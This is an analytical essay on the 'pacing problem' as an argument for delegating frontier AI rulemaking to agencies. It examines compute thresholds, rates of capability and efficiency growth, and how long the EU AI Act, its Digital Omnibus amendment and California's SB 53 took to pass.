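# The pacing problem as an argument for delegating frontier AI rulemaking to agencies

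## What is the pacing problem, and how does it become an argument for delegation?

The pacing problem is the gap that opens when a technology changes faster than the law governing it. Writers have found it in nanotechnology, genetic testing, electronic surveillance, online privacy and, more recently, artificial intelligence. The gap seems widest for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best systems improve significantly from one month to the next, while a major law "typically takes years to draft, negotiate, and implement".

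Many people who accept that description argue that legislatures should set the aims and leave the detailed rules for frontier AI to an expert body that can rewrite them quickly. They may be right, but the conclusion does not follow from a difference in speed alone.

### Goals from the legislature, numbers from the agency

A *statute* is a law passed by a legislature. A *treaty* is a binding agreement between states. A state usually joins by ratifying it, which in many countries requires a vote in parliament. An *agency* is a public body, run by unelected officials, that makes or enforces rules under powers granted by statute. Its binding rules are *regulations*, and *rulemaking* is the process of writing, changing or repealing them. In *delegation*, a legislature or the parties to a treaty authorise another body to make binding rules.

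In the Clean Air Act, for example, the US Congress set the goal of air clean enough to protect people's health and left the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to decide how much ozone is too much. In 1990 the EPA's *threshold*, the measured value above which a rule applies, was 0.12 parts per million, averaged over one hour. Congress expected the science to change, so the Act requires the EPA to review the threshold every five years.

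Congress also did the opposite in the same statute. States had repeatedly missed the ozone standard, and in 1990 Congress added a series of increasingly strict requirements for those that kept missing it. It tied these requirements to the 0.12 figure itself. Seven years later the EPA changed both the strictness and the form of the standard, and the requirements no longer made sense. Resolving the mismatch took extensive litigation and a round of new regulations.

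AI laws rely on thresholds too. A common one is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model. A legislature can write the figure into the statute, or it can describe the kind of model it is worried about and let an agency set the figure. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned from Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, describes thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools". It recommends that policymakers provide a way to change the number and, if necessary, replace the metric. Letting an agency replace the metric gives it much more power than letting it change the number, because an agency that can count users instead of compute is choosing which companies the law is about, not just adjusting a rule.

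### Where the idea comes from

In 1986 the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress on science, was already warning that technological change was "now outpacing the legal structure that governs the system". In *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), Larry Downes proposed a general law that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change only incrementally. He mostly welcomed this difference in pace.

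The pacing problem is that "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation", as Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, put it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends*. He and two other Arizona State professors used the term as the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (Marchant, Allenby and Herkert, 2011). The book brought together lawyers, ethicists and engineers, and writers on AI still cite it.

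Marchant argued that legislators write laws as if circumstances won't change, and gave the ozone ladder as one example. Marchant also argued that the institutions that could fix such laws, in every branch of government, have been getting slower while technology has sped up.

Legislatures can deal with only a few of the issues before them, and often take one up only after a disaster. After they act, they may not return to the subject for decades. In 1958 Congress banned any food additive that causes cancer in animals, at a time when people thought carcinogens were rare and could be eliminated from the diet. Scientists soon found traces of possible carcinogens in almost every additive and in most natural foods. Regulators tried to exempt trivial risks, but courts held that only Congress could do that, and Congress did not do so until 1996.

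Agencies have to produce more and more analysis, partly because statutes require it and partly to withstand lawsuits. Scholars of administrative law argue that added procedures and lawsuits have made agency rulemaking slow and rare, a problem they call *ossification*. Marchant acknowledged that researchers dispute its extent and causes. Courts follow precedent to keep the law stable, and a single case can take years. When a federal appeals court ruled on Microsoft's business conduct in 2001, some six years after the events, the judges remarked that six years "seems like an eternity in the computer industry". As a result, some technologies end up under obsolete rules, and others under no meaningful oversight at all.

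Closing such a gap requires either slowing the technology or speeding up the law. Marchant thought history gave little hope of slowing a technology, especially one with economic or military value, and concentrated on speeding up the law. He listed nine options, including quicker rulemaking procedures, statutes that expire unless legislators renew them, mandatory periodic reviews, and industry self-regulation. Another option was to hand decisions to a new independent body, but he counted ordinary agencies among the institutions that had become too slow.

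Marchant wrote the best-known statement of the pacing problem, but it does not argue for agency rulemaking. For AI, he favours "soft law", meaning guidelines, codes and standards that are not legally binding, as he argues in *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*. He concedes that companies have little reason to follow a guideline that hurts their profits, but still concludes that soft law "may be the worst form of governance, except for all the others".

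Others developed the second remedy into an argument for delegation. Tekla Emborg did so for the European Union in Verfassungsblog's *The EU's Pacing Problem* (2023), written as negotiators finished the EU's AI Act. The European Commission's first draft, from 2021, had no definition of general-purpose AI, and in the last weeks of talks in 2023 the negotiators were fighting over how to fit such models in. To avoid a repeat, Emborg suggested wide use of *delegated acts*, binding measures by which the Commission changes details of a law unless the European Parliament or the Council, where the member states' governments sit, objects. The scope of this power in the Act was still disputed. The Commission's draft let it amend only the particular uses on the Act's list of high-risk AI, within areas that legislators had fixed, while Parliament wanted to let it add or remove whole areas. Emborg acknowledged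 that delegation involved "some sacrifices to democratic legitimacy" but thought the right to object kept them acceptable. Emborg also kept the other remedy open, urging policymakers to work out what an emergency brake on highly capable AI would look like in practice.

### Collingridge's dilemma

People often conflate the pacing problem with an older idea. *The Moral Check* (2026), a paper on AI governance, cites both David Collingridge and Marchant for a single "classical pacing problem". But Collingridge described a different problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, he wrote, "when change is easy, the need for it cannot be foreseen." By the time people learn what harm the technology does, businesses and habits have grown up around it, and change has become slow and expensive.

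A parliament that could pass any law overnight would have no pacing problem, but it would still face Collingridge's dilemma. In the early years its members would not know what to write, and in the later years they would be legislating against an entrenched technology. Faster lawmaking would likewise solve only some of the problems with AI. If developers learn to build dangerous models with less training compute than the threshold in a statute, a prompt amendment can deal with that. But if a developer has published a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, and thousands of people have copied them, no amendment, however prompt, will bring the copies back.

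A fast agency addresses the first kind of failure. It may also help with the second, since officials who follow a technology closely can act on new knowledge before a design becomes hard to change. Andrew Askland makes roughly this case for early legal engagement in his introduction to the book by Marchant and colleagues. But when nobody yet has the relevant knowledge, an agency is no better placed than a parliament, and an early rule can itself lock in the wrong design.

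### The argument in five premises

Set out in full, the case for delegation runs like this:

1. Frontier AI changes within months.
2. Fixed rules about it therefore soon misfire, missing dangerous models or burdening harmless ones.
3. Legislatures and treaty parties cannot revise those rules in time.
4. Agencies can.
5. The harm from outdated rules exceeds the cost in democratic control.

Legislatures and treaty parties should therefore give agencies the power to write and change the rules.

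Few advocates state all five, but Kornbluh (2026), in *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*, comes close. Kornbluh calls for a regime "fit for a technology that moves fast", in which Congress writes duties into statute and an expert agency is modelled on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The essay also endorses a plan by Senator Mark Kelly that divides labour as the Clean Air Act does. Several agencies would have six months to define and publish hazard levels for AI and the safeguards that each level requires. Kornbluh writes that Congress's reliance on agencies was already suffering from "industry capture and sclerotic process", so the plan includes firm deadlines, and default rules that take effect if the agency misses one.

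One industry proposal would put the expert body partly outside government. Deutscher (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis calls for creation of AI standards body* that Hassabis wants an organisation that would update its tests of frontier models every quarter, and later more often. It would be modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a nonprofit that polices American brokers and is funded by the firms it regulates. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) reply in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that FINRA functions only because securities statutes and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, stand behind it. They want Congress to "establish a new expert agency" for technology. Speed is a small part of their reasoning, and their main complaint is that the US government keeps stretching laws that Congress wrote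 for other industries. An agency could remedy that even if AI stopped advancing.

Ramzanali and Lenhart mention a press report that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Some people who want strict regulation also have doubts, and theirs are more awkward for the five premises. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) support a licensing system that would require developers to get government approval before releasing a powerful model, but they warn that "administrative procedure may prove too burdensome for fast-paced AI regulation". They largely accept the first three premises but doubt the fourth.

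Their doubt exposes an ambiguity in the words "in time". On a weak reading, premise 4 requires only that agencies be faster than legislatures, while on a strong reading they must be fast enough for the technology. If a parliament needs five years to change a rule and an agency needs two, the weak reading is true, but the agency is still too slow for models that change within months. The weak reading may be enough to justify some delegation, since a two-year-old rule will usually fit better than a five-year-old one, but it does not support the promise that rules will keep pace. Faster AI progress strengthens premise 1 but also makes the strong reading of premise 4 harder to satisfy.

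The first four premises are empirical, and researchers can check them against the dates on which developers released models, legislators amended statutes and agencies finished rules. Premise 2 depends on drafting as well as speed, because a duty to take reasonable care will age more slowly than a figure for training compute. It also covers several kinds of failure, which *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), by the legal scholar Lyria Bennett Moses, distinguishes: missing restrictions, uncertainty about how old rules apply to new things, rules that catch too much or too little, and rules that have lost their point. Changing a number would fix some of these failures, but others need a new law.

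Premise 5 is a value judgement. Applying it requires an estimate of how much damage an outdated rule does, but no measurement can settle how much damage justifies taking a decision away from people whom voters can remove. Some lawyers would add that a lag can have merits. Warren Burger, later Chief Justice of the United States, wrote in 1967 that it was not the law's role "to keep fully in pace with science", and Marchant acknowledged that slow law provides stability and sometimes prevents premature rules.

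The disagreement over premise 5 predates AI. In 1982 Guido Calabresi, an American legal scholar, considered who should update outdated statutes and rejected agencies. He thought they would not update statutes often enough, which is a doubt about premise 4, and that they were open to capture by the companies they regulate and not majoritarian enough. He preferred judges, though US federal judges are not elected either. Emborg, writing in Verfassungsblog, thought that elected institutions' power to object to a delegated act or revoke the delegation answered much of the worry. Where an agency's rules take effect without any such check, the drawbacks of delegation in premise 5 are greater, so outdated rules must do more harm before delegation is worthwhile.

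## How quickly does a rule about frontier AI go out of date?

How quickly a rule about frontier AI goes out of date depends mostly on what it measures. A threshold set at a fixed amount of training compute can be outdated within two years. A duty to take reasonable care may last for decades, but it gives developers much less guidance. Premise 1, that frontier AI changes within months, is well supported. Premise 2, that fixed rules soon stop working as intended, is true of only some rules.

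### How fast the models change

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, tracks progress by the length of the tasks that models can finish. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then give the same tasks to a model. The model's *time horizon* is the task length, in human working time, at which it succeeds half the time. From 2019 to 2025, time horizons doubled about every seven months, or grew a little more than threefold a year, as METR (2026) confirmed when it revised its tasks in January. They are now doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold a year, according to METR's November update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

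The speed of AI progress has surprised even people who follow it for a living. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the longest time horizon on METR's software tasks would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. The record was then about five hours. By early March the next model's time horizon was estimated at about 12 hours, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, called the forecast much too conservative.

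The estimates for single models are less certain than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for errors in METR's figures for how long people need for each task. A consistent error of plausible size would raise or lower the estimate of a model's time horizon by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Premise 1 depends only on the doubling time. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could still change the doubling time, but ErnestScribbler lacked the data to test for this bias.

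A more serious limit is that the trend comes mainly from tasks whose answers a computer can check. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. Even on this task, the newest models had moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" in a year. This matters for rulemaking because some dangerous abilities are much easier to check than others. An exploit for a software flaw either works or it doesn't, so developers can train a model to hack much as they train it to code. A rule about hacking will therefore probably go out of date sooner than one about political manipulation, which is harder to check.

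Progress may also be speeding up, because developers now use AI to do AI research. METR studied this at Anthropic in October 2026. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR's central estimate was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't easily check the estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

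### Strong models below the line

The EU sets its threshold for training compute at 10^25 FLOP, and California and New York set theirs at 10^26 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining frontier model*). Such a threshold is practical because a developer can estimate the figure before training begins and an inspector can verify it afterwards. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, points out that compute is only a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk. The link between compute and capability changes every year.

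A compute threshold goes out of date partly because developers learn to get more out of the same computation, through better network designs, better training methods and, probably most of all, better data. A small model can also learn from the outputs of a large one, a technique called *distillation*. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities and took about 3% of the compute. Counts of a small model's compute usually leave out the compute that went into the larger model, so a company could train one model above the threshold and sell several below it that are nearly as good.

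Reasoning models have weakened the link further. They work through a problem at length before they answer, and a training threshold doesn't count that work because it happens when somebody uses the model. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of running models to reach a given score on five benchmarks has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. At that rate, a $50,000 car would cost $296 after two years, according to Roodman and Bye (2026) in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

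Reasoning models are also trained differently. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with its reasoning model o3. After the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, the two were about equally good at prediction. Yet GPT-4o's capability score was 127 and o3's was 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on tasks and the training process rewards success. OpenAI later trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5 by using a smaller model and concentrating on the later stages of training, according to *AI software progress* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI.

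A developer has now provided direct evidence that the 10^26 FLOP threshold misses strong models. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company had released that year took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. His remarks appear in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. McCandlish said that a rule relying on that threshold alone had failed to cover the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic had been recommending a threshold of 10^25 instead since June.

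According to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a thread on the forum LessWrong, the figure includes the later stages of training. One commenter cautioned that the word "most" means Anthropic's largest models could still exceed 10^26. Anthropic also thinks it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so its models may be unusual, and other developers generally keep their figures secret. Still, McCandlish expected the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most other developers, which makes it hard to read the disclosure as a way of burdening competitors.

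### What 10^26 FLOP buys after two and four years

Suppose a legislature sets a threshold at 10^26 FLOP because it is worried about what a model of that size could do at the time. Let *g* be the factor by which the compute needed for those abilities falls each year. After *t* years a developer can reach them with

10^26 / g^t FLOP,

while the number in the statute is still 10^26.

*g* is hard to choose because estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, from a 2024 study. Anson Ho's February 2026 review for Epoch AI, *The least understood driver of AI progress*, gives a best guess of 10, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 50. Ho's guess covers all stages of training, while most of the underlying studies mainly reflect the first. The table uses Ho's best guess, both ends of Ho's 80% range, and 3, the central estimate of two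 of the statistical studies in the review.

| Yearly factor *g* | Basis | Compute needed after two years | Compute needed after four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Low end of the 80% range | 2.5 × 10^25 | 6.3 × 10^24 |
| 3 | Two statistical studies | 1.1 × 10^25 | 1.2 × 10^24 |
| 10 | Best guess | 10^24 | 10^22 |
| 50 | High end of the 80% range | 4.0 × 10^22 | 1.6 × 10^19 |

On the best guess, training a model with the abilities that worried the legislature takes a hundredth of the original compute after two years and a ten-thousandth after four. Even at the low end of the estimate, it takes a quarter of the original compute after two years.

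Some estimates are higher. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks the least compute any model has used to reach each level of capability. MIRI wants governments to halt the development of more advanced AI, but its measure suits this question well, because a compute threshold starts to fail as soon as one developer uses less compute than the threshold to reach the capabilities it was meant to cover.

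The four-year figures are much less reliable than the two-year ones. OpenAI used roughly 3 × 10^23 FLOP to train GPT-3 in 2020, and it is hard to believe that a thirtieth of that will soon be enough to train a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP today. Ho has a similar doubt about past progress. A factor of 10 a year would mean a million-fold gain in the six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, and their designs are not that different.

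One explanation is that *g* isn't a constant. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) compares the Transformer, the network design behind current language models, with the older LSTM design. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10^15 FLOP, but 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. If efficiency gains grow with the size of the training run, some of the measured progress comes from larger runs, and a developer working far below the line will benefit less than the formula assumes. On this reasoning, the paper's results imply a gain of only about 2.2 times a year. However, the experiments stopped at 10^18 FLOP, and the paper extrapolates from them to 10^23.

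The data are also sparse. GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4 with roughly a fifth of the training compute, and it came out about a month later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that a careless analyst could compound this one comparison into a yearly efficiency gain of 5^12, or more than 200 million times.

A legislature could try to avoid this problem by indexing its threshold, as many tax laws index their brackets to inflation, but nobody knows *g* well enough to set the yearly factor. Over four years, a yearly factor of 2 would lower the threshold 16-fold, while a factor of 50 would lower it more than six-million-fold.

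The 10^26 figure is already three years old. President Biden used it in an executive order in October 2023, as a placeholder until the Department of Commerce wrote something more detailed. No known model passed it until xAI released Grok-3 in February 2025. Even if *g* is only 3, abilities that would have taken 10^26 FLOP in October 2023 now take less than 4 × 10^24.

### Ordinary models above the line

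Growing training budgets cause the opposite failure, in which models that nobody considers exceptional end up above a fixed compute threshold. Training compute for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, and Epoch AI estimates that the largest known training run, for Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

Epoch AI has identified 33 models trained with at least 10^25 FLOP, and another 22 that might have been, in a list that runs to about mid-2025. The list includes the original GPT-4, from 2023, at 2.1 × 10^25. Only two models have estimates above 10^26: Grok-3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, whose estimate is speculative.

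Figures for later dates are mainly forecasts. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027, with alternative scenarios of 10 and 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028.

McCandlish's disclosure is a reason to treat the forecasts for 10^26 with caution, because he said that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Anthropic uses. When a developer publishes too little, Epoch AI infers training compute from benchmark scores, and in tests on models with known figures those estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. At the end of 2026, there is better evidence that strong models fall below the 10^26 threshold than that ordinary models are accumulating above it. The 10^25 threshold already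 covers ordinary models, such as the original GPT-4, which few people would now call a frontier model.

David Sacks, a former AI adviser in the Trump administration, objects that the proposed 10^25 FLOP line is about 100 times below the roughly 10^27 FLOP of leading models. He said it would burden smaller developers to the benefit of richer ones, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Sacks and McCandlish could both be right about the numbers, since some developers use far more compute than others, but they disagree more deeply about what the line is for.

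A threshold meant to keep covering the same abilities has to fall by a factor of ten each year, on Ho's best guess, while one meant to cover only the few largest training runs has to rise about fivefold a year. A legislature that asks an agency to keep the number up to date without choosing between these aims has delegated the main decision rather than a technical detail.

California's legislators changed the scope of SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Governor Newsom later vetoed, within a few months. The May 2024 version covered models above 10^26 FLOP and any model likely to perform as well as a 10^26 FLOP model of 2024, so that it would also cover models that reached that performance with less compute. After complaints that the bill would stifle innovation, legislators dropped the performance test and added a requirement that training cost more than $100 million. As computing became cheaper, this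 requirement would have excluded more and more models above 10^26 FLOP. An agency could have changed the compute figure from 2027, but changing the dollar figure would have required a new statute.

### Tests, companies and general duties

A law could drop the proxy and test what a model can do. The abilities it targets may stay dangerous for many years, but the tests soon become too easy. Most of the tasks behind METR's original time horizons, published in March 2025, took people eight hours or less. METR enlarged the set in January 2026, but according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), few tasks remained that the best models couldn't do. Cotra noted that the uncertainty range for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. An agency would struggle to prove in court that such a model exceeded, say, a 20-hour limit. By November METR had again introduced harder tasks.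 An evaluator can replace its tests like this, but a test written into a statute would have become nearly useless within about a year.

Biden's order also had a broader definition, which covered models that could substantially help non-experts make biological or chemical weapons, among other dangers. That definition needs little updating, but someone has to decide which tests show that a model meets it and revise those tests as models improve. This is a better job for an agency than moving a compute threshold, because a legislature that adopts such a definition has already said what it is worried about.

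Another approach is to regulate the company instead of the model. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue for this in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), and suggest a company's spending on AI research and development as one possible trigger. A new training technique doesn't suddenly move a company across a spending threshold, and the duties can extend to models the company uses internally and never releases.

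Spending thresholds also go out of date, though more slowly than the link between compute and capability changes, if Ho's best guess is right. Epoch AI found that investment in hardware for the largest training run had grown about threefold a year. If spending on research grew at the same rate, a threshold set near the highest current spending would be about nine times too low to single out the leaders after two years. The law would still apply to fairly few companies, because not many can spend billions on AI.

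Company criteria are weakest against imitators. If *g* is 10, an ability that cost $100 million in computing costs about $1 million two years later, even if chips get no cheaper, and a firm far below any spending threshold can afford that. A revenue test also misses a well-funded laboratory with nothing yet to sell. Adding a compute test does not help if a developer must meet both. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, reserves its heaviest duties for developers that have trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue, so a rich company whose models all stay under the compute line avoids those duties.

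General duties go out of date most slowly. *Technology-neutral* rules describe a result, such as fraud or injury, and apply whatever technology produced it. Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, argues that the law of torts, contracts and crimes is as ready for AI as it was for earlier inventions, because "Fraud is still fraud." What counts as reasonable care also changes with knowledge and practice, so the legislature doesn't have to amend the rule.

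Judges and juries still have to update what a general duty requires, usually after someone has been harmed. A developer deciding this month whether to release a model gets little guidance from a duty to be reasonable, especially if no court has ruled on a similar case. Premise 2 therefore supports letting agencies set numbers and tests, but gives little support to letting them rewrite the underlying duties.

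### The case for leaving rules alone

An outdated rule may still be better than a constantly changing one. Dickinson thinks legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general". He argues that officials cannot learn enough about a fast-moving field to write detailed rules well, and that the largest companies are likely to shape whatever rules emerge. Frequent revision also makes planning harder, since a developer that plans a training run around one threshold may face another before the run is over.

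Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, makes a related argument using the financial concept of a *real option*, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. The option has value because the holder may learn something in the meantime. Rinehart argues that a regulator holds a similar option and gives it up by acting early, so when technology gets ahead of the law, the best response is often to wait and see where problems arise.

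A simple model shows when waiting pays. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a technology is dangerous, a rule that prevents the harm costs *K*, and one year's wait would settle whether the danger is real. Acting now costs *K* in any case. Waiting costs *K* only if the technology proves dangerous, but in that case society also suffers the harm *L* that occurs during the year. Waiting is cheaper on average if

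p × (K + L) < K, or equivalently p × L < (1 − p) × K.

If the chance of danger is one in ten, waiting a year is better unless the harm during that year would be more than nine times the cost of the rule. A problem like a badly designed shopping assistant would rarely cause that much harm.

Critics of waiting reply that some harms are irreversible. If an AI model helps someone start a pandemic, no later rule will undo the deaths, so *L* can be many times larger than *K*, enough to make up for even a small *p*. The calculation also assumes that a year's wait brings knowledge before the worst damage, but waiting gains nothing if the first clear evidence of danger is the disaster itself. The theory of options can even favour precaution. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that uncertainty about environmental damage is a reason to delay an irreversible development. Applied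 to AI, their reasoning would sometimes mean delaying the release of a model instead of the rule.

Rinehart addresses the objection that the risks are too high to wait. He answers that the US government already has robust tools, including consumer protection law, the power to recall products and more than 500 AI-relevant federal regulations, standards and other documents. For threats to human survival, he thinks detection matters more than prevention. But detection helps only if someone can act between the warning and the harm, and a recall cannot retrieve model weights once they have been published.

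The possibility of irreversible harm doesn't settle the argument for early rules either. Nobody has a good estimate of *p* or *L* for the worst outcomes, and an advocate can justify almost any rule by making *L* large enough. Rules can be hard to reverse too. Congress took 38 years to relax its ban on carcinogenic food additives. If an early AI rule locks in a poor design or a few dominant companies for that long, *K* is much larger than the first year's compliance costs.

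Waiting is also more useful to institutions that can act quickly. A body that can act within weeks can wait until the evidence is fairly clear, but one that needs years has to start while it still knows little. Rinehart argues against new AI bills, but his argument fits rather well with a law that gives an agency power early, on the understanding that the agency will rarely use it.

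## How slow are legislatures?

Legislatures usually take years to write a major AI law. But the EU amended its AI Act in eight months, California passed a frontier AI law in under nine, and legislatures have passed enormous laws within days in emergencies. Whether they can revise AI rules in time, contrary to premise 3, depends largely on what is delaying them.

### The EU AI Act

An EU law starts with a proposal from the European Commission. Parliament and the Council each adopt a position, then negotiate a common text and vote on it.

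The EU's AI Act took a little over 39 months to go from proposal to entry into force. The Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021. The Council agreed its position in December 2022 and reached a deal with Parliament on 9 December 2023, according to the Council of the EU's *Timeline*. Parliament approved the deal in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial intelligence act*. The EU published the Act on 12 July 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August.

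The technology changed a great deal in those 39 months. The Commission's draft had no rules for general-purpose AI, and Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) write in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* that ChatGPT's popularity "surprised" EU legislators in 2023. But they were only partly surprised. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023), people were already calling for rules on such systems in August 2021, and Slovenia added an article on them while chairing the Council in the second half of that year. The Council's position of 6 December 2022 also covered general-purpose AI, and can hardly have been a reaction to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released only six days earlier.

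Parliament added its own, more detailed rules in June 2023, and by then the main difficulty was disagreement. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct instead of binding rules. Agence Europe, a Brussels news service, reported that negotiators settled the question during the first 22 hours of the final talks and that Parliament's approach seemed to have prevailed.

The slow procedure helped in one respect. If the EU had passed the 2021 draft of the AI Act within six months, the new law would have contained nothing about the general-purpose models that soon mattered most. Because the bill was still under negotiation, legislators could add rules for them without starting again.

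The Act's rules also took effect in stages after it passed. Its bans applied from February 2025 and its duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, but the Commission could not fine the providers of those models until August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT's release. Legislators chose these delays to give companies and authorities time to prepare. The delays are part of the pacing problem, but passing the Act faster would not have removed them.

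### Amending the Act in eight months

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed to amend the Act with the Digital Omnibus on AI (an *omnibus* is a law that changes several others at once). The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of the duties it postponed were due to apply. The table compares the timelines of the two laws in days.

| Stage | AI Act | Digital Omnibus |
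|---|---|---|
| Proposal to Parliament's negotiating position | 784 | 127 |
| Parliament's position to a deal with the Council | 178 | 42 |
| Deal to entry into force | 236 | 81 |
| Total | 1,198 | 250 |

The main change delayed the rules for high-risk AI, such as systems that employers use to screen job applicants. Legislators moved the start date for stand-alone systems from August 2026 to December 2027. For systems built into regulated products, such as lifts and toys, they pushed back the start date by a year, to August 2028.

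The delay is awkward for advocates of delegation because the legislature had finished its part on time, but the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow did not exist. The Commission had asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write them in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard only in October 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would enforce the rules. The recitals of the Omnibus, officially the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), cite both delays as grounds for the postponement.

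*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a mid-2024 survey of 29 European specialists, who largely agreed that whether AI rules stay useful will depend more on implementation and enforcement than on technical detail or scope. The sample was small and included very few people from industry, but the Omnibus bore out their view within two years.

The new law also contains a ban that the Commission had not proposed. Around the start of 2026, people used Grok, xAI's chatbot, to produce sexualised images of real people. Parliament and the Council responded by banning AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about eleven months after the scandal. It should stay fairly current as the technology changes, because it sets no technical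 threshold. A provider whose system could foreseeably produce such images must have reasonable safeguards, judged under the recitals against the state of the art.

The EU can amend an AI law quickly when a large majority wants to. Parliament passed the Omnibus by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* reports. The fixed date of 2 August also helped, because without an amendment by then, the old duties would have taken effect before the standards were ready.

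But this was an easier amendment than most. Moving a date takes much less drafting than designing a new duty, and few people will defend images of that kind. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real". Raposo thinks that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the EU only bought itself time. Someone who thinks the Act demands too little could make the same complaint, because legislators moved fast partly by avoiding the hard questions.

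The Commission had wanted the high-risk rules to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards were available, with final cut-off dates. Parliament and the Council kept the cut-off dates but declined to delegate to the Commission the power to start the rules sooner.

The speed reduced scrutiny. Niestadt (2026), in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, a briefing for members of the European Parliament, notes that the Commission made no separate impact assessment, saying its amendments were "technical in nature". Its call for evidence ran for only four weeks. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, objected that the proposals went far beyond targeted changes. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against EU institutions, found maladministration in how the Commission had prepared three other urgent proposals, but did not rule on this one. For one of the three, the Commission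 had cut a consultation to less than 24 hours over a weekend, according to Agence Europe's *European Ombudsman points to procedural shortcomings*.

Even eight months is a long time for a compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, which is Anson Ho's best guess, a threshold that was right when the amendment was proposed would be about five times too high when the amendment entered into force. If it falls threefold a year, the threshold would be about twice too high. These errors are much smaller than those that build up over a four-year wait, but a parliament would have to revisit the law almost every year to keep them that small, and few laws are revisited that often.

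### California and Congress

California's SB 53 took just under nine months to become law. State senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 January 2025, and Governor Newsom signed it on 29 September. Early versions dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. Wiener added the core of the law, the duties for frontier developers, only in July, and the legislature passed the bill about nine weeks later, at the end of its session.

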